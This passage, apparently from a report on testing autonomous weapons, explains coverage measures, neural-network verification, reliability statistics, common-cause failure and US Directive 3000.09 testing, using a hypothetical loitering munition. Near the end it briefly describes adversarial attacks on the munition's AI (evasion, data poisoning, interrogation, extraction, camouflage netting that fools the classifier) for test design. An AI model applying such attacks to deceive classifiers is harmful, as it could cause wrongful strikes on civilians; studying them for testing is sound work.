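A designed experiment uses a small number of runs to estimate how much each factor affects performance. The testers vary several factors at once in a balanced pattern and fit a formula to the results. They might find that the munition's detection rate falls by three percentage points for every extra 100 metres of height and by five points in rain. The formula then predicts the rate for combinations they did not try.

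The method guarantees estimates with a known margin of error, provided that the formula has roughly the right shape. That assumption is often reasonable for physical quantities such as a missile's range, which tend to change gradually. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that it holds for autonomous decisions because the output can change abruptly, which also undermines sampling. A designed experiment could show that rain generally makes the munition perform worse but could easily miss a narrow set of conditions in which the munition mistakes a bus for a tank.

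### Searching for failures

Automated failure search looks for such narrow sets directly. A program might start with a simulated bus that the munition's classifier scores at 0.40 for "armoured vehicle". It changes the sun height, smoke and viewing angle slightly, keeps any change that raises the score, and repeats this until the score passes the 0.90 threshold or time runs out. This can find a rare failure in far fewer runs than random testing, because the program uses the result of each run to choose the next.

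Any failure the search finds is definite, at least in the simulator, and engineers can replay and study it. But finding no failure does not show that none exists. Sparrow and colleagues called efficient search a key to dealing with the state space but warned that it might not be enough.

An annual contest for software that checks neural networks gives some idea of how much a search can miss. One test set has 186 queries about small networks with five inputs, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each query asks whether a network ever breaks a given rule within a given range of inputs. Several tools settled all 186 queries, so we know that the networks broke the rule in 47 of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a deliberately simple tool that follows the slope of the output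 found 38 of the 47 violations, while SobolBox, which combines sampling with optimisation, found 42. The tools had only about two minutes per query, so longer searches might have done better, but a network that processes camera images has many thousands of inputs instead of five.

Searching for failures in simulation also depends on the simulator's accuracy. Farrell and colleagues describe a study that checked an existing robotic system for grasping space debris. Its experiments showed that some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation did not match the limits of the physical hardware. Similarly, if a simulator renders smoke inaccurately, the search may report failures that could never happen and miss some that could.

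### Code and neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests execute, and aviation authorities require such measurements for critical software. If no test has run a line, nobody has checked what it does. The missing minus sign that sent the munition to the wrong place south of the equator could be in a line that runs only on southern missions. A coverage report would then flag that line if no test had included such a mission.

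Code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests execute, works poorly for a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on learned numbers, while its code performs mostly the same multiplication and addition for every picture, so one photograph of an empty field may execute nearly all of it. NIST says that such structural measures do not apply to many AI components, so coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether the tests are adequate. It has also called existing statistical and structural measures "terribly inadequate" for many problems with autonomous systems. NIST develops input-space tools itself, but its criticism of code coverage seems right.

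Researchers have proposed *neuron coverage* as a replacement. It is the share of a network's internal nodes that at least one test has activated. A toy classifier shows its weakness. Suppose it receives only a vehicle's heat *h* and length *l*, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and has two internal nodes:

- *a* = max(0, 2*h* − *l*)
- *b* = max(0, *l* − *h*)
- score for "armoured vehicle" = *a* + *b*

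A single test with *h* = 0.4 and *l* = 0.5 gives *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. Both nodes are active, so neuron coverage is already 100%. Yet a small, hot object such as a campfire, with *h* = 0.65 and *l* = 0.3, scores 1.0, so the munition would attack it. Full neuron coverage guarantees only that each node has been active at least once, not that the classifier gave the right answer then or will do so for other inputs.

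### How a proof covers infinitely many inputs

A formal proof can establish that a program has a property for every input in a given range, even if the range contains infinitely many inputs. Suppose that parked buses have a heat between 0.2 and 0.4 and a length between 0.5 and 0.6, and the testers want to show that the toy classifier never scores one at 0.90 or more. They can follow the ranges through the network:

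1. The value 2*h* − *l* lies between −0.2 and 0.3, so *a* lies between 0 and 0.3.
2. The value *l* − *h* lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so *b* does too.
3. The score *a* + *b* is therefore at most 0.7.

This proves that no bus in the range reaches the threshold. But the limit of 0.7 is too high, because *a* and *b* cannot both be at their highest for the same bus. If the threshold were 0.60, the calculation would not show whether a bus could reach it, and the testers could then consider two cases. If *a* is active, the score simplifies to *h*, which is at most 0.4. If *a* is zero, the score is *l* − *h*, which is also at most 0.4, so no bus in the range scores above 0.4.

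Each node of this type can be either active or zero, so a network with *n* nodes may need up to 2ⁿ cases, which is another form of the state-space explosion.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid checking most of the cases. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft; the contest queries above concern the same family of networks. Each network had 300 nodes, so a naive proof could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm searches for an input that would break the property. It temporarily allows some nodes' values to violate their formulas, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only when necessary. If the search ends without finding such an input, the property holds for the whole range.

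Katz and colleagues proved that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and never if it was close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The improvement was large, but the problem is *NP-complete*, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

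### What tools could prove in 2025 and 2026

The field has grown since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and the report on the 2026 contest ranks thirteen. Both reports still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

Three of the 2026 tools settled every ACAS Xu query within about two minutes each, although the original proofs took anything from seconds to days and some never finished. The following results from Ladner and colleagues show how the provable property shrinks as the number of inputs rises:

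| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds | All 12 settled: 6 proven, 6 refuted |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice obeys a rule over a range of flight situations | All 186 settled: 139 proven, 47 refuted |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture do not change its label | 160 of 200 settled: 127 proven, 33 refuted |

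A proof can cover much or all of the inputs that the first two kinds of network will encounter, but each proof for an image classifier covers only slight variations of one picture. The team that proposed the image queries, which also built the winning tool, left out pictures that a basic method could already verify, so the last row understates what is possible for an average picture.

Network size alone is a poor guide to progress. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but it was the subject of only 18 queries, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, a newer design, had to be cut down to about 70,000 parameters. In another set of queries, a camera in a room moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

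Making a classifier's stability easier to prove also reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained to make such proofs easier, using small colour pictures in ten categories. One labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of the pictures a tool could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, which is less than 1%. A classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove stability for 35.5%. A munition that mislabelled more than four pictures in ten would be of little use, even if its makers could prove that its labels were stable.

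Proof tools can have faults too. In the main part of the contest, two of the thirteen tools gave 94 and 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. Computers also round numbers, so a result very close to a boundary can change depending on the machine or software that runs the network. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

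### Why nobody can prove "never attack a civilian"

To prove that a weapon has a property, engineers must first state that property precisely, which they can do for some parts of a weapon. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, give the example "the weapon cannot fire while turret is still rotating." This property can be stated precisely because the turret's rotation and the firing command both correspond to definite values in the software. Engineers could similarly prove that the example munition never begins an attack when its estimated position is outside the search area, although the proof would not show that the estimate is right.

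Engineers cannot translate the rule "never attack a civilian" into a condition on pixels. They would have to specify every image that shows a civilian, in any posture, lighting, clothing or degree of concealment. That specification would itself be a perfect civilian detector, and they could install it instead of the classifier.

Developers might use a second neural network to define who counts as a civilian. The proof would then establish that the munition never attacks anyone whom the second network labels as a civilian, but that network could be wrong. Or they might start from photographs that people have labelled and prove that the munition's response stays the same when each photograph is altered slightly. With 10,000 photographs, the proof would cover only those images and slight variations of them.

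An image does not always show whether a person is a civilian. If a farmer and a fighter in the same clothes produce the same picture, a classifier that uses only the picture must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Sparrow and colleagues describe a similar limit for radar, where some background objects may be indistinguishable from a stationary target. Then no design using that sensor alone can perform as desired.

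Engineers can instead prove a more cautious property, such as that the munition never attacks when its person detector reports anyone within 50 metres of the target. This could save lives, but its value depends on how often the detector misses people, which engineers would again have to test. Haugh and colleagues also warn that any change to a system can invalidate its proofs. If engineers retrained the classifier on pictures of a new enemy vehicle, they would have to prove the system's properties again.

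### Who says what the right answer was

Every test needs a way to decide whether the system did the right thing. Software engineers call this an *oracle*, and they call the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*.

When software follows exact written rules, a software model of those rules can serve as the oracle. For example, Armstrong and Mayo tested a module based on TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on commercial aircraft, and used a formal model of TCAS to supply the correct output for each test.

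Oracles of this kind exist for only some of the example munition's behaviour. A simulator records where it places each tank and bus, so it can check automatically whether the munition identified them correctly. But a person has to judge whether attacking a correctly identified tank was right if the tank stood beside a clinic or its crew was climbing out. At ten seconds each, reviewing the 244 million runs would take about 680,000 hours, or some 377 years for one full-time reviewer.

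Adding reviewers would not necessarily produce agreement. Whether the civilian harm from an attack is excessive depends on the military advantage, and two experienced officers may weigh that advantage differently. The testers could take a majority vote, but a pass would then mean only that the munition did what most of the officers preferred.

Testers can sometimes check whether two of a munition's decisions are consistent without knowing the right decision for either. Mirroring a picture from left to right should not change the decision, and adding a group of children beside a tank should not make the munition more likely to attack. A computer can run millions of such checks without a person judging any of the pictures. But a munition that attacks every ambulance, mirrored or not, would pass the mirror test.

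The oracle problem also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers need access to a system's internal picture of the world and a specification of what a correct picture would contain. This specification is hard to write because the system may represent the world quite differently from a person, and because the information that matters depends on the mission.

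Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but not tried to avoid a collision. Writing before the investigation had finished, they listed several possible explanations. The software might have misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged the pedestrian's position. It might have predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the danger correctly but left the response to the human driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms. In that last case, the car would have behaved as designed, and a test that judged the car against its design would have passed it.

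## How much failure-free trials can prove

Suppose the testers of the example munition solved both the sampling problem and the oracle problem. They could then draw trial flights at random from the situations the munition will meet in war and score every flight correctly, but they would still need a very large number of flights to show that wrongful attacks are rare.

### The number of trials

A trial here is one complete flight, and a failure is an unintended engagement during that flight. If a munition fails with probability *p* on each flight, and flights are independent, it completes *n* flights without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A munition that fails on one flight in 1,000 would therefore complete 1,000 flights without failure about 37% of the time, so such a record is weak evidence that a munition's failure rate is below one in 1,000.

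Testers need enough flights that a munition with a failure probability of *p* or more would rarely produce a clean record. At confidence level *C*, "rarely" means with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*)
3. *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. The formula gives these numbers of flights, all without a single failure:

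| Claimed limit on failures per flight | Flights at 95% confidence | Flights at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a munition fails on less than a fraction *p* of flights takes about 3 ÷ *p* flights without a failure. Thirty perfect flights would show only that it fails on fewer than about one flight in ten. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 flights, or about 1,500 hours at half an hour per flight, which a well-funded programme could manage. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million flights, or about 171 years of flying time.

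The 95% means that a munition worse than the claimed limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The 95% figure is easy to misread as the probability that the munition is safe.

These numbers also apply only if there are no failures. If one flight ends in a failure and the testers leave the munition unchanged, they need about 4,740 flights in total to support the one-in-a-thousand claim. Simulation makes it practical to run many more trials, since ten thousand simulators at one run a minute would finish three million runs in five hours. But the resulting claim would hold for the real munition only as far as the simulator is accurate.

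### From one flight to a whole force

Armed forces would use such a munition many times, so even a failure rate of one in 1,000 could lead to wrongful attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of flights, *n*, multiplied by the chance of a wrongful attack on each flight, *p*. If the munition only just meets the one-in-1,000 limit, 10,000 flights would lead to about 10 wrongful attacks. At one in 10,000, the expected number falls to one, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is still 63%. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were an example of this effect.

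If the armed forces will fly the munition *N* times in war, *p* must be at most 1 ÷ *N* for them to expect no more than one wrongful attack. The formula then requires about 3*N* failure-free trials, so testers would have to fly the munition about three times as often as the armed forces ever will in war.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. Suppose an observer knows only that a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*), so the chance of doubling the failure-free record is always 50%. If flights are counted instead of hours, a munition with 2,995 failure-free flights has a 50% chance of completing another 2,995 without failure and a 23% chance of completing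 another 10,000.

### The limits for aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers first met this problem in software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, close to what civil aviation demands. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

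They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can check quickly. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The exception would apply to the example munition if a trial needed only a stored picture and a computer. But a trial of the whole targeting chain needs a real flight, so it can't run much faster than real use.

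Developers usually fix the faults that tests reveal, and statisticians have built *reliability growth models* to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as its developers removed six faults. The model predicted that reaching the aviation-style target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

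Early fixes help most because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. A program can contain many such faults, so removing any one of them barely improves its reliability.

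*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the trial-count formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the same cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

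Kalra and Paddock were less pessimistic about injuries and crashes, which happen far more often than deaths. A few million miles could show that a car causes no more of them than a human driver. A fleet of a thousand cars would finish the 275 million miles in about 15 months, and a company can keep counting miles while its cars carry passengers. Evidence is harder to accumulate for a munition with an explosive warhead, because it destroys itself in every attack and armed forces may go years without using it in war.

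It is less clear how far these limits apply to autonomous weapons, since nobody has proposed that a loitering munition should fail only once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because guarding against a system's own faults competes with guarding against the enemy. Trials could support a claim of one failure in 1,000 flights, but they would be impractical for showing a failure rate so low that a large force could expect almost no wrongful attacks.

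### Combining trials with other evidence

Testers usually have some evidence before the trials begin, which may include design reviews, simulations, proofs about some components and experience with earlier weapons. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the trial results. An assessor states a *prior*, which expresses how likely different failure rates seem before the trials, and then updates it with the results. This gives a probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which the classical 95% confidence level does not provide.

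When trials produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, which can contain more confidence than the evidence supports. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious version of the method for self-driving cars. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most some target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

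Suppose the assessors of the example munition have a prior confidence *θ* that it fails on at most one flight in 10,000. Call that target *ε*. They want to be 95% sure that the failure probability *p* is no worse than one in 1,000. The least favourable prior places all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, and all the remaining belief just above *p*, where a bad munition is hardest to catch. After *n* flights without failure, their confidence is at least:

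*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives the number of flights:

| Prior confidence | Failure-free flights needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence could save thousands of flights, but the assessors in the last row need no trials because they already believe what they set out to show. Littlewood and Strigini gave a more extreme example. Testers who want to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before they start.

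Much therefore depends on where a figure such as 90% comes from, and one possible source is the maker's record. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successful earlier munition types would therefore give 90%. But each of those eight must have met the one-in-10,000 target, and establishing that would take about 30,000 failure-free uses for each type. The new munition would also have to resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

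Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of confidence for cars, a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a stop. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods because it may not need machine learning. Similarly, a boundary check could justify strong confidence that the munition will stay inside its search area, but the check adds no evidence that the munition can tell a tank from a combine harvester.

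### How war breaks the assumptions

Both the classical formula and the Bayesian calculation assume that the trials resemble real use, the results are independent, the system stays the same and each result is scored correctly. A constant, independent failure rate is a worse approximation for a weapon in war than for a car. Even for cars, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not strictly hold, though they consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

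**The trials must represent real use.** Suppose the munition fails on one ordinary flight in 10,000, but on one flight in 50 over farmland at harvest time. If the testers fly all 2,995 trials in spring, they have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If a fifth of the wartime flights then take place over the harvest, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.00408, or one flight in 245. That is about four times the limit the trials appeared to establish. If a fifth of the trials had also been harvest flights, the testers would have seen about 12 failures.

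The testers could correct this mistake if they knew about the harvest and where the war would take place. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because they could not measure how demanding each environment was. Zhao and colleagues' method can handle a move to a new environment, but the assessor has to supply a justified belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

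An adversary creates a more serious difficulty. Trials estimate an average failure rate across situations, and an average of one in a million can hide a situation in which the munition always fails, if that situation arises on fewer than one flight in a million. Suppose a certain pattern of netting over a lorry makes the classifier mistake the lorry for an armoured vehicle. This pattern might never occur by chance in three million flights. An enemy who discovered it could put the netting over every lorry, and the unchanged munition would then fail on most flights.

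More random trials do not solve this, because how often the dangerous situation occurs depends on what the enemy chooses to do after the trials have ended. Testers can employ people to attack the system as an enemy would, but if those people find no failures, no formula converts that result into a failure probability.

**Independence.** Suppose the testers fly the 2,995 trials over 30 days, about 100 a day, at one range. If the day's light and the vehicles on the range largely determine the result, the flights within a day mostly repeat each other. In the worst case the testers have only 30 independent trials, which support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in ten flights instead of one in 1,000.

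In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for correlated runs by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. The assessor must then state how confident they are that the runs are correlated, and whether a failure makes the next run more or less likely to fail. This makes the assumption explicit, but the assessor still needs evidence for it.

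A record of failure-free flights applies only to the version that flew, so if engineers retrain the classifier after 2,995 flights, the count starts again at zero. Most changes are probably harmless, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on the damage from a bad fix. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards. If the munition received an update every month and testers made 300 flights after each one, those trials alone could never show a failure rate below about one in 100 flights.

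Discarding all the old evidence would be too pessimistic if an update changed only one component. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after a change as two related unknowns, so some of the old evidence still counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes later work that lets assessors carry over evidence if they can argue that the change was an improvement. That argument is harder to make in war, where engineers may rush out an update because the enemy has changed its behaviour. The munition and its surroundings then change together, and refusing the update would leave a known weakness in place.

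Some systems change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and warns that a system that retains information between tasks changes from one week to the next. The paper covers AI agents that assist headquarters, and the example munition keeps no such memory. But the paper's proposal that test evidence should have defined expiry conditions would suit a munition too, since a change in enemy tactics can suddenly make the munition's trial results obsolete.

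*Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) goes further. It summarises earlier workshops as finding that past behaviour cannot predict future behaviour for software and cyber risks, particularly in systems that keep learning. This seems too strong for a fixed program in stable use. Even Littlewood and Strigini, who were not optimists, accepted that engineers could often predict modest levels of software reliability accurately.

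The calculation assumes that testers score every flight correctly. Suppose they recognise only half of the munition's wrongful attacks, because they record some civilian pickups as military. A clean record of 2,995 flights then supports an upper limit of one failure in 500 flights instead of one in 1,000. Kalra and Paddock did not have this problem with road deaths, which are hard to miss.

Safety precautions can also prevent a trial from showing what the weapon would have done. If a range officer aborts a flight just before the munition dives, analysts have to work out what it would have hit. Salako and Muhammad describe the equivalent problem in cars, where a safe outcome after emergency braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Analysts can simulate the missing outcome, but the result depends on the model they use.

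The type of failure also matters, because overlooking a tank is a failure but not an unintended engagement. Salako and Muhammad found that when records count failures without separating false alarms from misses, even assessors who try to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims. They assume in their calculations that each outcome is labelled correctly.

### Programs that fail together

If one program is not reliable enough, engineers can use *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Engineers would then need to test each version only to a failure rate of one in a million to claim a far lower rate for the whole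 system.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs. At that rate, two independent versions would fail together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were substantially more common than independence predicts, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

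Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The result doesn't show that using several versions is useless. Littlewood and Strigini concluded from this and other experiments that diverse versions improve reliability, but much less than they would if their failures were independent.

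Separate teams can make the same mistake, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, every version fails on 7% of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on an average of 0.0007 of all inputs. But two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² = 0.000049 of all inputs, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, even though neither team influenced the other.

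Testing is unlikely to reveal joint failures in a very reliable system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Engineers could test them for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), interest in N-version programming has revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Versions written by the same model seem especially likely to share mistakes.

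### Weapons that fail together

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one fault makes several supposedly independent parts or units fail at once. A batch of munitions is more vulnerable to this than the students' programs were, because every munition carries the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force.

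Suppose an army launches 200 example munitions in one morning, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrongful attack. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.2, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one wrongful attack and practically no chance of ten. Now suppose every failure comes from a condition that all 200 munitions meet together, such as an unfamiliar farm vehicle common throughout the district. Then there is a 99.9% chance of no wrongful attacks and a 0.1% chance of 200.

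Real cases would lie between these extremes. Testers who fly one munition at a time, on different days and in different places, can estimate the one-in-a-thousand figure. But to learn how much the failures would coincide, they would have to fly many munitions together under the same conditions, and repeat this often enough to encounter a condition that arises on one morning in a thousand.

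## How armed forces test autonomous weapons

Armed forces cannot fly a munition millions of times before using it, so they combine a limited number of live trials with simulation, expert review and monitoring after the weapon enters service. The United States has published its rules for this in Directive 3000.09 and several testing manuals. The example munition would go through the American process in roughly this order.

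### Review before development

Before formal development could begin, the munition would need approval from three senior officials: the under secretary of defence for policy, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Except in the largest programmes, the Department of Defense considers formal development to start after the preliminary design review.

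No finished munition exists to test at this point, so the officials examine the design and the plans. They have to verify that the munition would complete its attacks within the area and time its operator intended, and that if it could not, it would break off or request further input from an operator. No operator would be available to give the example munition that input, so it would have to break off. The officials also check that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

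The test plan has to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a weapon that could do more harm by mistake needs stronger evidence. The directive sets no required number of flights or maximum failure rate. But it has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which suggests that its drafters saw a need for such figures.

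### Exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. The makers of the example munition could avoid the review by adding a radio link and requiring an operator to confirm each target, unless they kept the old behaviour as a setting for use under jamming.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both exemptions require the targets to be *materiel*, meaning military equipment rather than people. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by disrupting a drone's electronics.

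The exemption for defending bases seems to cover the Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode, at least against missiles. There is a good argument for the exemption, since such weapons have to react within seconds and a supervisor can still intervene. But air-defence weapons also carried out the best-documented mistaken attacks. The Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and a rule that limits a weapon to attacking materiel does not protect the crew of an aircraft that the weapon mistakes for a missile.

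Weapons exempt from review by senior officials must still go through the directive's testing, which applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon regardless of how the department buys it.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior reviews if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver does not appear to cover testing, because its clause refers to the review provisions and not to the section on testing. A weapon with a waiver should therefore still be tested, but the senior officials would not have to confirm before its first use that the tests had taken place or what the results were.

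The directive counts a weapon as fielded once a unit has it for operational use, even if the weapon is officially a prototype. An army therefore could not avoid the review by sending a few hundred "experimental" munitions to a war.

### From simulation to the test range

Engineers carry out *developmental testing* while they can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses the new problems that arise at this stage when a system relies much less on a human operator or has none.

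Simulation is a natural starting point because testers can generate thousands of search areas and put a school bus beside a tank without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions. It also requires testers to check the simulator, especially how faithfully it represents the weapon and its surroundings.

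*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects real parts of a weapon to a simulated world. Testers could mount a munition's camera, heat sensor and computer on a bench and project scenes onto the sensors. The computer's steering commands would go back to the simulator, which would show the view from the munition's new simulated position.

This setup can reveal faults that a fully simulated munition would not have. Suppose the classifier needs 40 milliseconds per picture on a developer's workstation but 200 on the munition's small processor. In a dive at 50 metres per second, the munition would travel an extra 8 metres before each new result. Engineers may also compress a classifier to fit it onto a small processor, and under the 2024 manual, testers should consider how this affects its performance.

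In a range trial, the complete munition flies in real wind, dust and light. It might carry an inert warhead and search among old tanks, tractors and heated dummies. These flights are expensive, so there may be only a few dozen. Sixty flights without an unintended engagement would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 20 flights.

The flights are probably more valuable as a check on the simulator. Suppose the classifier gives a tractor a score of 0.35 in simulated dust but 0.80 in real dust. The testers would then know not to rely on the simulated results for dusty conditions, however many runs they had.

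### Operational tests against an opponent

*Operational testing* examines whether military units can use the weapon successfully in realistic conditions. Soldiers plan the missions and launch the munitions, and may do so in ways the engineers did not expect. Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testing against a static set of targets is not enough.

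For the example munition, the testers might give an opposing team two weeks and a small budget. The team could cover some lorries with netting, watch which ones the munition dives on, and copy the successful pattern the next day. A list of countermeasures written before the trial would not include such patterns, because the team finds them by learning from every flight.

The 2024 manual adds attacks on the AI itself. In *evasion*, the enemy alters what the sensors detect so that the software gives the wrong answer. *Data poisoning* corrupts the examples the software learns from. An enemy might also *interrogate* a system by sending it many inputs and studying the responses, or *extract* information from it, perhaps after capturing it intact.

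How much testers learn from a trial like this depends heavily on the opposing team. A team that has only a general description of the munition will probably find fewer weaknesses than one that has taken it apart, and a real enemy is likely to capture one of the munitions eventually.

### What the 2024 manual asks testers to measure

The manual starts with the AI model's *accuracy*, *precision* and *recall*. Accuracy is the share of objects that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of the objects it labels as targets that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

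Accuracy, recall and precision can differ greatly. In the earlier example with 10 armoured vehicles among 1,000, the munition's classifier had an accuracy of 98.96% and a recall of 95%, but a precision of only 9.5 ÷ 19.4 = 49%. Requiring testers to report precision therefore improves on reporting accuracy alone. But precision depends on the base rate, so testers also have to report the mix of vehicles.

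The manual separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and adjust it with the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both can evaluate the finished model consistently. The testers keep the fourth, the *independent test set*, to themselves. It has to contain new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

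Withholding the fourth set prevents developers from tuning the munition to the test, but this protection weakens each time testers reuse the set. If testers report that the munition failed on pictures of combine harvesters, the developers will add harvesters to the training data. The munition may then pass the same test while still failing on some other machine that neither group has thought of. The manual suggests letting the independent set grow over time, which should help.

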